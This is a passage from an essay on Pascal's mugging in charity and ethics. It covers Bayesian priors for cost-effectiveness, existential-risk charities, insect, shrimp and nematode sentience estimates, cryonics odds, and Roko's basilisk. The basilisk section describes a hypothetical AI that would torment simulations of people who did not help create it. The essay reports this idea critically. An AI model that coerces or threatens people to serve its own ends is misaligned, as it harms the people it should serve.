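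The prior's bell-curve shape is harder to defend. When an estimate's error is as large as the estimate, the evidence favours the claimed value over zero by odds of only about 1.65 to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. A normal prior with m = 1 and s = 1 gives a charity less than one chance in 10^200,000 of doing 1,000 units of good, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence.

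Some charities are far better than average. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. In a normal distribution, fewer than one case in hundreds of billions lies more than seven standard deviations above the mean. He thought a donor with a normal prior for charities' effectiveness would have to treat smallpox eradication as a probable hoax.

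A prior with a heavier tail gives extreme values a higher probability. In a power law, the probability that a charity does at least X units of good is X^−α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If a rough estimate of X barely changes that probability, the estimate adds roughly X times the probability of X to the expected value.

| Prior | Chance of at least 1,000 | Chance × 1,000 | Chance of at least 1,000,000 | Chance × 1,000,000 |
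|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| α = 1.5 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.03 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |
| α = 1.11 | 1 in 2,100 | 0.47 | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.22 |
| α = 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a claim gets bigger but the evidence for it gets no better, it matters less when α is above 1 and more when α is below 1, which leaves the donor vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky similarly said the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises.

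The row for 1.11 comes from *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, an EA Forum post that fits that value to estimates for global health programmes in the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on the costs and benefits of treatments. The value is just on Karnofsky's side of the line. A claim a thousand times larger loses only about half its weight, so evidence that slightly more than doubled its odds would make up the difference. The fit is uncertain, because errors in the estimates tend to make the tail look heavier than it is, and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, also fits the data.

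A log-normal prior also reduces large claims much less than a normal one does. GiveWell has published the derivation, which applies the same weighted average to logarithms. Suppose the median charity does one unit of good, charities typically differ from it by a factor of ten, and an estimate of 1,000 could also be wrong by a factor of ten. The adjusted median is about 32 and the adjusted mean about 120. A claim of a million with the same relative error would have an adjusted median of 1,000. Karnofsky said that a log-normal version of his analysis gave much the same picture, but that can be true only if bigger claims also have bigger relative errors.

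The difference is clearest when there is good evidence of an exceptional result. If careful trials gave an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1, the normal prior would adjust it to about 500, a value that both the trials and the prior make practically impossible. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) compares priors for estimating the ability of baseball batters, where star players raise the same problem. With a normal prior, the correction grows without limit as a player's record moves away from the average, whereas a Cauchy prior, whose tail behaves like the α = 1 row, gradually loses its influence on the estimate. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) derives a similar result for a family of heavy-tailed priors, where the correction shrinks in inverse proportion to the signal. In simulated experiments with very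 heavy-tailed effects, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that adjusting estimates with a normal prior was worse than leaving them unadjusted.

So a donor can stop assuming a bell curve and keep most of Karnofsky's advice. With α at 1 or a little above, she can believe strong trials of a remarkable vaccine and still give little weight to a guess of 1,000. But she can no longer dismiss a claim just because it is big enough.

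### The reply on behalf of existential risk charities

The fullest reply is Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, funded the paper and stood to gain if donors accepted its conclusion.

Kaas starts with a case in which Karnofsky is right. A charity has a 50 percent chance of being worth 1, a 0.01 percent chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. The possibility that it is worth 1 contributes 50 times as much expected value as the possibility that it is worth 100. An analysis then estimates the charity's value at 100, and it is four times as likely to give this result when the true value is 100 as when it isn't. The ratio falls from 50:1 to 50:4, so the possibility that the charity is worth 1 still contributes most of the expected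 value.

Kaas objects that existential risk charities claim returns so high that only an extreme prior could reduce them to mediocrity. His most concrete example is asteroids. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century. With generous rounding, removing that risk for a century saves 10,000 present lives in expectation. Searches that ruled out an imminent impact of that size cost about $100 million, or roughly $10,000 per life. His figure for international aid is $1,000 per life, so the searches would match aid's value per dollar if humanity's whole future were worth ten times as much as everyone now alive. The claims made for AI safety charities were even larger.

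He also tried a power law with α = 1.5 for lives saved per million dollars, with a minimum of 10. Under this distribution, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Most of the million are obviously not candidates for saving that many, since nobody expects a donkey sanctuary, for example, to save 100,000 people. If a donor could narrow the field to 100 charities, one of which saves 100,000 lives, picking one of them at random would do as well on average as choosing a charity certain to save 1,000.

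Evidence can also overcome a very low prior quickly. The odds against a stranger in a foreign city being an old friend may be billions to one, yet a good look at his face is enough to recognize him. Karnofsky made a similar point in his response. If someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10^100 and announces it, a listener who had given that number one chance in 10^100 will believe it at once. The evidence is convincing in these examples because a stranger would be very unlikely to have exactly that face, and a false announcement would be very unlikely to name exactly that number. A rough estimate of enormous impact is weaker evidence, because enthusiasm or a mistake in one step can easily produce one when the charity achieves nothing.

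Karnofsky agreed with the title of Kaas's post. He wrote in the comments that a vast possible gain neither rules a charity out nor shows that it is a good one, and that his argument counted only against charities without a strong case for their impact. He did not object to small probabilities as such, and would pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, for any N, provided the calculation was robust. He therefore rejected bounded utility as a way to deal with muggers.

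He also said that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. Bed nets have indirect effects too. A child who survives may help others, and there is a small chance that this chain leads to something enormous, so the gap between bed nets and a speculative charity may be much smaller than the raw figures suggest. Nick Beckstead, who had proposed this reading, added that smallpox eradication looks extraordinary in hindsight, but it counts against a prior over expected returns only if people could have known at the time how good it would be.

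Kaas tried to estimate some of these indirect effects. He guessed that saving one life in a poor country might, through economic growth, bring forward the settlement of space by about 25 milliseconds. He reckoned that delaying settlement by a year would do only as much harm as a one in several billion chance of extinction. His guess is hardly robust, and it leaves out any effect of growth on safety. But Karnofsky's argument depends on the indirect effects of bed nets being large, and nobody has measured those either.

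The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kaas denied that donors must support the first charity to name a big enough number, and said that organisations probably overstate their own effectiveness. His argument removes a general reason for dismissing existential risk charities, but the case for any particular charity still needs evidence about what that charity does.

### Long shots that grantmakers fund

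Karnofsky went on to run a foundation that looks for long shots. It began as a GiveWell project, became Open Philanthropy, and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. In the essay that introduced "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was open to work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, because a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. Coefficient Giving now says it has no built-in preference for high or low risk. It expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for much of the good.

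A 10 percent chance is far higher than the odds in a Pascal's mugging. A foundation that makes 20 unrelated grants, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. If its first hundred grants all fail, it has good reason to think that its estimates were wrong. Bostrom's Pascal, whose chance of success is one in 10 quadrillion, could hand over a wallet every second for the age of the universe and expect to succeed only about 40 times.

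Policy campaigns are usually bets of this ordinary sort. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 5 percent chance of winning a rule worth $100 million to the public, for an expected value of $5 million. If the chance is really 0.5 percent, the expected value drops to $500,000 and the campaign isn't worth funding. The funder therefore needs a roughly correct estimate of the probability, and the results of earlier campaigns can help provide one.

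Some policy claims are harder to check. In 2026, Coefficient Giving introduced a tool for thinking about the value of raising the annual rate of US technological progress by 5 percent for one year. Valuing success is useful, but someone still has to estimate whether a campaign for a policy would win and whether the policy would then work. If those estimates are guesses and the potential benefit is large enough, the proposal has the same weakness as the 1,000-unit charity.

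A December 2025 comparison by Coefficient Giving gives some evidence of how far careful evaluators disagree about such work. Its estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's own. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more policy work and other long shots, the gap was roughly threefold, up from 1.27 in 2022. Different researchers had looked at different grants, so the cause is hard to isolate. A threefold disagreement can easily change which grant looks best, though it is much smaller than the roughly thousandfold difference between 1,000 and 1.001.

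Research on tuberculosis or malaria is an ordinary bet too, although most projects will fail. The diseases kill people now, and a good result in one laboratory helps all the others. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports progress on both diseases, along with three million sickle cell tests across 40 countries and welfare reforms for chickens in Europe. This list shows that some of the bets succeed within a funder's lifetime, though not how often they fail. The positronium research in Dyson's Wager has no comparable record and could not acquire one.

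GiveWell still prefers better-measured programmes. In 2025, it generally considered grants that it estimated to be at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its spending averaged about 16 times the benchmark. It mostly applies its scepticism to the inputs, for example by marking down the effects that studies report, and doesn't run Karnofsky's formula on the final figure. Coefficient Giving, the long-shot funder, also relies on GiveWell's work. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, calling the increase a one-off surge.

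GiveWell also spends money to check its estimates, which Karnofsky said the explicit approach gave donors no reason to do. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* describes a growing number of grants for research, scoping and pilot programmes. One paid for a household survey in six Indian cities to learn how much fortified flour people eat and who in the household eats it. According to GiveWell (2026), the answers resolved some of the uncertainty about cost-effectiveness and informed the decision to renew the programme's funding. If the survey had found that hardly anybody ate the flour, the estimate would have fallen sharply. Bad news could not undermine the case for the charities that Karnofsky's correspondents favoured at "any imaginable probability" in the same way, because supporters could still cite the size of the possible benefit.

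## Insects, shrimp and nematodes

About 10^18 insects are alive at any time, more than 100 million for each human. Nobody knows whether insects are sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pain or pleasure.

Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to the claim that insects feel intense pain. If there are 10^18 insects, the expected number that can suffer intensely is 10^17, about 12 million times the number of people. Nearly all the expected suffering in the world is then insect suffering. Counting an insect's pain as a thousandth as bad as a person's still leaves a ratio of about 12,000 to one.

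*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* answers readers who called this argument a mugging on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The post argues that the mugging could at most justify ignoring really low probabilities, such as one in ten trillion, because anyone who also ignored 10 percent risks would have to accept playing Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers. It adds that the insects exist, while the mugger's payoff may not. It concedes that the charge might be fair from someone at least 99.99 percent certain that insects have no intense experiences, but argues that there are no grounds for such certainty.

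The reply is right that 10 percent isn't tiny. But a Russian roulette player can work out the odds by counting the chambers, and there is no similar way to work out the odds that insects feel pain. One LessWrong commenter suspected that people say "1 percent" to sound cautious because it is a small number in everyday life, and that a properly small number would make insects negligible. If insect pain were as bad as human pain, the number would have to be below one in 100 million to do that. When asked what figure to use instead, the commenter had no idea. It is reasonable to distrust a guess of 10 percent, but that distrust isn't a reason to believe the probability is as low as one in 100 million.

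The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues look for eight signs of sentience, such as whether painkillers change an animal's response to injury and whether it will accept some harm for a reward. They found strong evidence of six signs in flies and mosquitoes and of four in ants. But entomologists have described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, which is hard to explain if the locust was in agony. Such reports are anecdotes, and experiments could show how typical they are.

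Insect charities differ from a foundation's portfolio of unrelated long shots because 20 grants to spare insects pain will all fail if insects feel nothing.

### Where the probabilities come from

Several animal charities take their figures from *Welfare Range Estimates* by Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how to do the most good. It covers 11 farmed species. A species' welfare range is how intense its pleasures and pains can get, relative to a human's. Multiplying the range by the probability that the species is sentient gives a weight for each animal.

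Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how the group estimated that probability. The group started with a prior based on three researchers' judgments. It then counted the animal's behaviours and abilities that might indicate sentience, and compared that count with the number that also occur in unconscious human processes. The probability rises if the animal's count is higher and falls if it is lower. An exponent of one quarter keeps the adjustment small. Duffy calls that choice somewhat arbitrary and says a half or a sixth would be equally justified.

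| Animal | Probability of sentience, mean | Probability of sentience, median | Weight, mean | Weight, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.876 | 0.904 | 0.326 | 0.327 |
| Shrimp | 0.434 (prior for crabs) | 0.311 (prior for crabs) | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.294 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Silkworms | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| *C. elegans*, a nematode worm | 0.068 | 0.004 | none | none |

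Rethink Priorities had not studied shrimp sentience, so it used its prior for crabs. For silkworms, it used its prior for earthworms. Its *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience* records that two of the four people on its invertebrates team thought publishing explicit probabilities was a bad idea.

### Shrimp

Farms kill around 440 billion shrimp and prawns a year, according to Rethink Priorities' *Shrimp*. Many die in a slurry of ice. Campaigners want farms to stun them electrically instead. This costs about $1 for every 1,000 to 1,500 shrimp, which is very little if shrimp can suffer.

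One critic, who has long worked on chicken welfare, objects that the evidence for sentience in the whiteleg shrimp, the main farmed species, is almost the weakest for any animal in the debate. Birch led a 2021 review that helped persuade the British government to include crabs, lobsters and shrimp in animal welfare law. Of the review's eight signs of sentience, Birch's team had high confidence in only one for the whiteleg shrimp, nerve cells that detect damage. They recommended protecting the whole group partly because a law covering only some shrimp would be confusing. In a 2024 book, Birch classed the whiteleg shrimp as a priority for investigation rather than a candidate for sentience. The brain regions that would combine information from different senses appear to have shrunk in this species.

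Defenders of the campaign answer that small brain regions can work well, that few people have done the relevant experiments, and that the better-studied crabs and lobsters are fairly close relatives. These are good reasons not to put the probability near zero, although the crab figure still isn't a measurement of shrimp. But the case for the campaign doesn't depend on that figure. If the probability were 0.04, less than a tenth of the crab mean, a dollar that changed how 1,000 shrimp died would still spare 40 of them in expectation.

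The critic's other point, which is harder to answer, is that anyone willing to act on so little evidence should care even more about insects, since there are far more of them and the evidence that they suffer is better. The critic would rather spend most of the money on chickens, which almost certainly suffer.

### Pascal's bugging

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends this reasoning as far as microbes. He assumes classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total pleasure minus total pain. Derek Parfit had shown that, on such a view, a huge population of people with barely any pleasure is better than a small, very happy one if the huge population has more pleasure in total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Sebo replaces the huge population with ants. If the ants would have more pleasure in total than the humans, we should, other things being equal,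 create the ants instead. This "rebugnant conclusion" follows even if everybody is certain that ants are sentient.

"Pascal's bugging" is Pascal's mugging applied to beings whose sentience is very doubtful. Sebo thinks the real test is a being with perhaps one chance in 100 million of feeling anything, in numbers large enough to offset the low probability, rather than a being with a 10 percent chance. Microbes certainly exist but are almost certainly not sentient, and Sebo notes that the mathematics is the same as for the mugger's beneficiaries, who would certainly be sentient but almost certainly don't exist.

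One reply made on behalf of insects is that advocates can't inflate the number of insects at will, because people can estimate how many there are. This reply is weaker than it seems, because an advocate who wants a bigger number can switch to a smaller creature. A LessWrong commenter extended this reasoning to electrons, which might have a one in 10^20 chance of being conscious and are so numerous that batteries would count as an atrocity.

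Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory. He thinks utilitarians might avoid them in practice, because we know so little about how to help microbes and because humanity's survival may determine how many beings live well in the distant future. But he warns that we do know a little, so our ignorance might not change the result. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, agree that certain ethical principles would require us to give humanity radically lower priority. They note that some people might find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

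### The nematode calculation

Two years after Sebo's paper, a dispute about nematodes began on the EA Forum. Grilo (2025) argued in *Debate* that charities using Rethink Priorities' weights should also count soil nematodes, mites and springtails (tiny insect-like animals), or explain why they don't. *Soil invertebrates*, a reference entry on the forum, notes that each of these groups far outnumbers all wild vertebrates and farmed animals.

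The table multiplies the number in each group by that group's weight. The shrimp and insect weights are Duffy's medians, with the black soldier fly's median used for all insects. Grilo supplied the nematode weight and, in a later discussion, the counts of nematodes and microbes. The microbe weight is invented for illustration, based on a one-in-a-billion chance that a microbe feels anything and a millionth of a human's range if it does.

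| Group | Number | Weight | Number × weight | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 × 10^9 | 1 | 8 × 10^9 | 1 |
| Farmed shrimp (deaths per year) | 4.4 × 10^11 | 0.029 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.6 |
| Insects | 10^18 | 0.014 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.8 million |
| Soil nematodes | 4.9 × 10^20 | 6.5 × 10^−6 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 400,000 |
| Soil microbes | 3 × 10^29 | 10^−15 | 3 × 10^14 | 38,000 |

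Each insect is given 14 trillion times the weight of a microbe, but the total for all insects is only about 47 times the total for all microbes. The microbes' total is still larger than humanity's, even though each microbe has almost no chance of feeling anything. These totals measure how much each group might be able to feel, not how much it does feel.

Grilo uses sums like these to estimate that GiveWell's top charities benefit soil animals 87,600 times as much as they benefit people. The people whose lives the charities save need food, and he expects the cropland used to grow it to hold fewer soil animals than the wild land it replaces. He also thinks these animals' lives are probably bad, so having fewer of them is an improvement. If their lives are good, the same donation does enormous harm. He puts the probability that the charities and campaigns he considered help nematodes at only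 58.7 percent.

He replies that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make it zero. In a simplified version of his example, a campaign is certain to increase farmed animals' welfare by one unit. It also has a 30 percent chance of reducing nematodes' welfare by 1,000 units and a 20 percent chance of increasing it by 1,000. The expected loss to nematodes is 300 − 200 = 100 units, so the campaign has an expected net loss of 99 units. But swapping the two probabilities would turn that into a gain of 101, and nobody knows enough about nematodes' lives to say which probability should be higher.

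The other dispute was over the 6.8 percent probability that nematodes are sentient. Grilo said this was much higher than the probabilities in a mugging. Laura Duffy, who had produced the figure, replied that she no longer stood by it. It was high largely because she had, without much thought, read one colleague's "probably not sentient" as 10 to 35 percent, while the other two had given less than 1 or 2 percent. She now put the probability much closer to zero, low enough to count as a mugging. Her colleague Bob Fischer added that the group had built its model for animals with good evidence of sentience. Grilo asked why the model then covered silkworms, whose probability of sentience was hardly higher, at 8.2 percent. Duffy answered that Fischer had included young insects to see what the model implied, and that a later book used a much shorter list.

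Another commenter, Nick Laing, put the probability below 0.0001 and called the argument a mugging, but said he wouldn't call it one at 0.07. Multiplying the whole nematode total by 0.0001 still leaves it 40 times as large as humanity's, so Laing can ignore nematodes only because he also disregards probabilities below some cut-off. Grilo accepts Karnofsky's adjustment for weak evidence, but argues that a prior covering every possibly sentient creature must be very wide, so even a rough estimate should shift it a good deal.

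### Different kinds of caution

Rethink Priorities has also examined what happens if donors are averse to risk. One of its examples compares a programme that raises the welfare of 100 million shrimp by 0.01 units each with one that raises the welfare of 1,000 people by 40 units each. The example assumes that shrimp have a 10 percent chance of being sentient.

| Attitude | Value of helping shrimp | Value of helping people |
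|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Extra weight on the worst outcomes | 190,000 | 40,000 |
| Aversion to achieving nothing | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Someone who mainly fears the worst outcome, which is that the shrimp are suffering in vast numbers, should help the shrimp. Someone who hates wasting money should help the people, because there is a 90 percent chance that the shrimp programme achieves nothing. The model represents this aversion to waste by squaring the probability of success, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, and 0.01 × 1,000,000 is 10,000. A dislike of betting on poorly known probabilities favours either helping people or paying for research on shrimp.

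Small changes can reverse the second result. The two programmes tie if the chance of shrimp sentience is 20 percent, and the shrimp programme wins easily if the chance is over 40 percent, as estimated for crabs. They also tie at 10 percent if the shrimp programme reaches 400 million animals. Aversion to waste makes a bugging harder, but a big enough population still overcomes it. Critics add that a donor with this attitude seems to care more about her own part in the result than about the animals. In another example, a programme for a million chickens, which are given a 90 percent chance of being sentient, beats both others under all three attitudes in the table.

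### Where the charge begins to apply

Fischer (2025), in *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*, reports that most of the hundreds of entomologists he has talked to think it reasonable to care about insect welfare. They kill insects for their work, but most prefer a method that doesn't distress the animal. He regrets having given talks that made the case sound like a wild gamble on enormous numbers. If two ways of killing a beetle cost the same, a modest chance that the beetle suffers is reason enough to choose the gentler one, without considering the other 10^18 insects.

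The charge of mugging therefore fails against ordinary concern for insects and against cheap improvements on shrimp farms. It is stronger against the claim that insects should come before everything else, because that claim depends on the 10^18 figure. Even there, the probability isn't tiny and further research could change it, so the dispute is mainly about evidence and how to add up small pains, and "mugging" is the wrong word for it. Fischer would give invertebrates at most about a tenth of the money spent on animals in the near term, partly because the organisations that help them couldn't yet use more.

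The charge of Pascal's mugging begins to be fair with soil nematodes. Estimates of the probability that they are sentient range from below 0.01 percent to 6.8 percent, and the calculation puts them ahead of humanity at either end. A given act is about as likely to harm them as to help them, and nobody has suggested anything worth doing for a single nematode. Funding research is easier to defend than changing how farmland is used for their sake, and Grilo also recommends research.

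Some of the disagreement is about the worms themselves. Grilo cites experiments in which *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, learned from experience and reacted more slowly to heat after a dose of morphine. More experiments might bring the estimates closer together, but they wouldn't settle whether a probability based mostly on judgment should count as much as one based on records. Grilo points out that British drivers face a risk of death of about one in four million per 100 kilometres, and nobody considers spending on road safety a Pascal's mugging. But that risk is calculated from recorded deaths, and there are no comparable records for estimating the probability that worms have feelings.

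## Cryonics, Roko's basilisk and other speculative rationalist proposals

People who sign up for cryonics are also betting on a probability that can't be estimated from past records. Cryonics companies store their customers' bodies in liquid nitrogen in the hope of reviving them later. The first customer, James Bedford, went into storage in 1967. No complex animal has ever gone through the full procedure and come back to life, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*.

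Cryonics has many supporters among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. Rationalists have also discussed much stranger ideas, such as Roko's basilisk, an AI that punishes people for failing to build it. Critics have compared all of these ideas to Pascal's wager, but the ideas have little in common besides a large payoff.

### Cryonics as a wager

Some supporters of cryonics argue like Pascal. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, many of them say that even a tiny chance of revival is infinitely preferable to certain death. The essay scores paying for cryonics at +1 if it works and −0.5 if it doesn't, and declining at −1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The totals are +0.5 for paying and −1 for declining, so the essay concludes that paying is the better bet.

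Adding the scores like this treats success and failure as equally likely. With a 5 percent chance of success, the same scores give (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × −0.5) = −0.425 for paying and 0.05 × −1 = −0.05 for declining, so declining is better. Paying is better only if the chance is above 20 percent. An advocate could turn this into a Pascal's mugging by raising the score for revival until paying was better at any probability.

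In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticised people who see a large payoff and infer that the probability must be tiny. He thought ordinary neuroscience gave cryonics a substantial probability of working, whatever the payoff. He argued that revival should be possible if brains store memories in the way scientists now think, no catastrophe disturbs the cryonics organisations, and technology keeps advancing towards its physical limits. He did not say how likely those conditions were.

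### A reader's estimate

One of his readers did, four years later. Yudkowsky had just rejected arguments from tiny probabilities in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). Someone asked in the comments how he could then support cryonics, since the usual case for it seemed to be a tiny chance multiplied by a monumental benefit. A reader who had signed up replied with four rough lower bounds, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

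- 0.95 that preserving the brain, or the information in it, is enough to preserve the mind
- 0.8 that freezing keeps this information in a form that a plausible future technology could recover
- 0.3 that a future society develops the technology, without extravagant energy costs
- 0.2 that the company keeps the body frozen throughout and somebody then chooses to revive it

The probabilities multiply to 0.0456, or about 5 percent. The reader was paying $20 a month for life insurance and membership dues, and would have waited until they were much richer if the price had been ten times as high. By contrast, Bostrom's Pascal would still have had a positive expected gain from handing over his wallet if it had held ten times as much money.

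Another commenter pointed out that the estimate omitted the chance of dying in a way that allows good preservation. Someone else had looked up causes of death and found that more than half of deaths in their own age group were sudden or destructive, compared with about 15 percent between the ages of 45 and 54. They had decided not to sign up before 40. Halving the estimate for a young customer lowers it to 2.3 percent.

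Estimates of this kind can also be too low, and a sceptic's invented number is no more reliable than an enthusiast's. Yudkowsky warned in the post that anyone can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing the steps that must all go right and omitting the alternative routes. He told a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi would have said 1 percent if he had expected that reply.

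### The evidence on brain preservation

Laboratories can test only some of these factors, mainly the 0.8. The best recent result comes from *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026). Vitrification cools tissue into a glass without forming ice crystals. The team vitrified slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and kept some in that state for a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. Their connections could still grow stronger after repeated stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning.

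Preserving whole brains was harder. Only one in three runs of the final procedure produced usable tissue, and the team again tested slices. "We only recovered slices," the lead author told Nautilus in *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?* The slices naturally deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours. The paper also warns against drawing conclusions about cryonics, because the experiments leave out the changes that occur around death and the cooling method is already near its size limit.

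Vitrifying a large brain takes high concentrations of antifreeze chemicals, which severely dry the tissue. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a LessWrong review of work on vitrified brains, describes images in which synapses are visible but nobody can trace the nerve fibres to check that the wiring is intact. Fixing the brain with aldehydes before cooling it gives clearer results. Future Timeline (2026) reports a study in which researchers treated whole pig brains this way and could trace the fibres, though no activity or memory returned. The researchers hope that such brains might one day serve as blueprints for computer emulations. Customers who doubt that an emulation would be them should also lower the 0.95.

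The only direct evidence that memory can survive freezing comes from a very simple animal. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that nematode worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after being frozen and revived. These worms have about 300 neurons, while a person has about 86 billion. One of the paper's own authors ran the experiment, and nobody has independently repeated it.

Experts disagree about whether brain preservation could work. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists how likely an ideally preserved brain was to keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Only about 8 percent of those invited took part, and one author works for a foundation that promotes such preservation. The median respondent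 expected a human brain emulation around 2125, so a customer who dies soon may need a century of storage. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American doctors. They gave a median probability of 25.5 percent that ideal preservation keeps enough information for revival.

The table uses some of these figures in the reader's calculation. The assumptions are that revival brings 40 more years of life rather than a thousand, and that the customer pays $20 a month for 50 years, or $12,000 in total.

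| Version of the estimate | Chance of revival | Expected extra life | Cost per expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's four factors | 4.6% | 1.8 years | $6,600 |
| Plus a 50% chance of a suitable death | 2.3% | 0.9 years | $13,000 |
| Also replacing the first two factors with the doctors' 25.5% | 0.8% | 0.3 years | $39,000 |
| Replacing them with 10%, the neuroscientists' lower cluster | 0.3% | 0.12 years | $100,000 |

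The survey questions don't match the reader's factors exactly, and there is hardly any evidence for the 0.3 or the 0.2. If these are far too high, the whole table is far too optimistic. Even so, the chance in the bottom row is 30 times the one in 10,000 that Yudkowsky gave as an example of a chance not worth planning a life around. People could reasonably accept or refuse any of these prices, as they do with expensive medical treatments that may fail.

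Revival could also go badly. Yudkowsky mentioned waking up in a dystopia and not being allowed to die, but considered this too exotic to offset the hopeful possibilities. A more ordinary objection is that $12,000 would prevent six malaria deaths at the price in Wilkinson's example. That may be a good reason to give the money away, but it would apply equally to a treatment that always worked.

### Roko's basilisk

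In July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko Mijic posted a five-step argument that later became known as Roko's basilisk. It is named after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the argument supposedly endangers anyone who reads it.

1. Someday there may be a superintelligent AI that is benevolent in every other respect.
2. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it would want people in the past to have worked on it harder.
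3. It can't change the past, but people alive today can reason about what it will do, and fear might motivate them.
4. It therefore commits itself to punishing those who knew that it might exist and didn't help, perhaps by tormenting simulations of them.
5. Anyone who has followed the argument now knows this, and should work tirelessly to build the AI.

The fourth step relies on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had developed. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing £1,000. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put £1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. The theory recommends taking only the closed box. Your choice can't change what is in the box now, but the predictor based its prediction on a model of how you choose. In Roko's argument, people today are the predictors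 and the AI makes the choice. If their prediction really depends on what the AI will choose, its threat can influence them before the AI exists.

Yudkowsky made two objections to Roko's basilisk. First, humans can't predict a superintelligence in the detail the threat requires. Someone in 2010 who imagines a vengeful AI will imagine the same thing whether or not the real one turns out to be vengeful, so the real one gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. Second, the threat's only purpose was to bring the AI into existence, and by the time it could punish anyone, it would already exist.

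People can also make such threats pointless by refusing to give in to them. *Extortion and Pascal's wager*, a short LessWrong post, suggests responding to a god that offers heaven and ignoring one that threatens hell. It acknowledges that hell might be a fact about the universe rather than a threat. That objection doesn't apply to Roko's AI, which punishes people only to influence them.

The only evidence for the threat is the story itself. It is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people who helped to build it, or who gave in to blackmail. This is the many-gods objection again, and here nobody can point to a tradition or an experiment that makes one AI more credible than another. LessWrong users invented a rival superintelligence whose purpose is to prevent the basilisk. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had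 been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota came to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she *kept* trying to save the world, which is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat.

Roko had mentioned that someone was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for five years. He rejected the argument, but he didn't want readers to obsess over it and worried that some variant might work. The ban made the idea famous. In 2014 Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and the singer Grimes named a character in a music video Rococo Basilisk. According to Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, only a few members ever took it very seriously. Rob Bensinger wrote in 2015 that Roko had offered the scenario as a reason *not* to build such an AI, though people have usually retold it as an appeal for help.

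### Simulations and infinite futures

A claim can be quite probable without helping anyone decide what to do. In his simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: virtually no civilisations become able to simulate people like us, those that can almost never do it on a large scale, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

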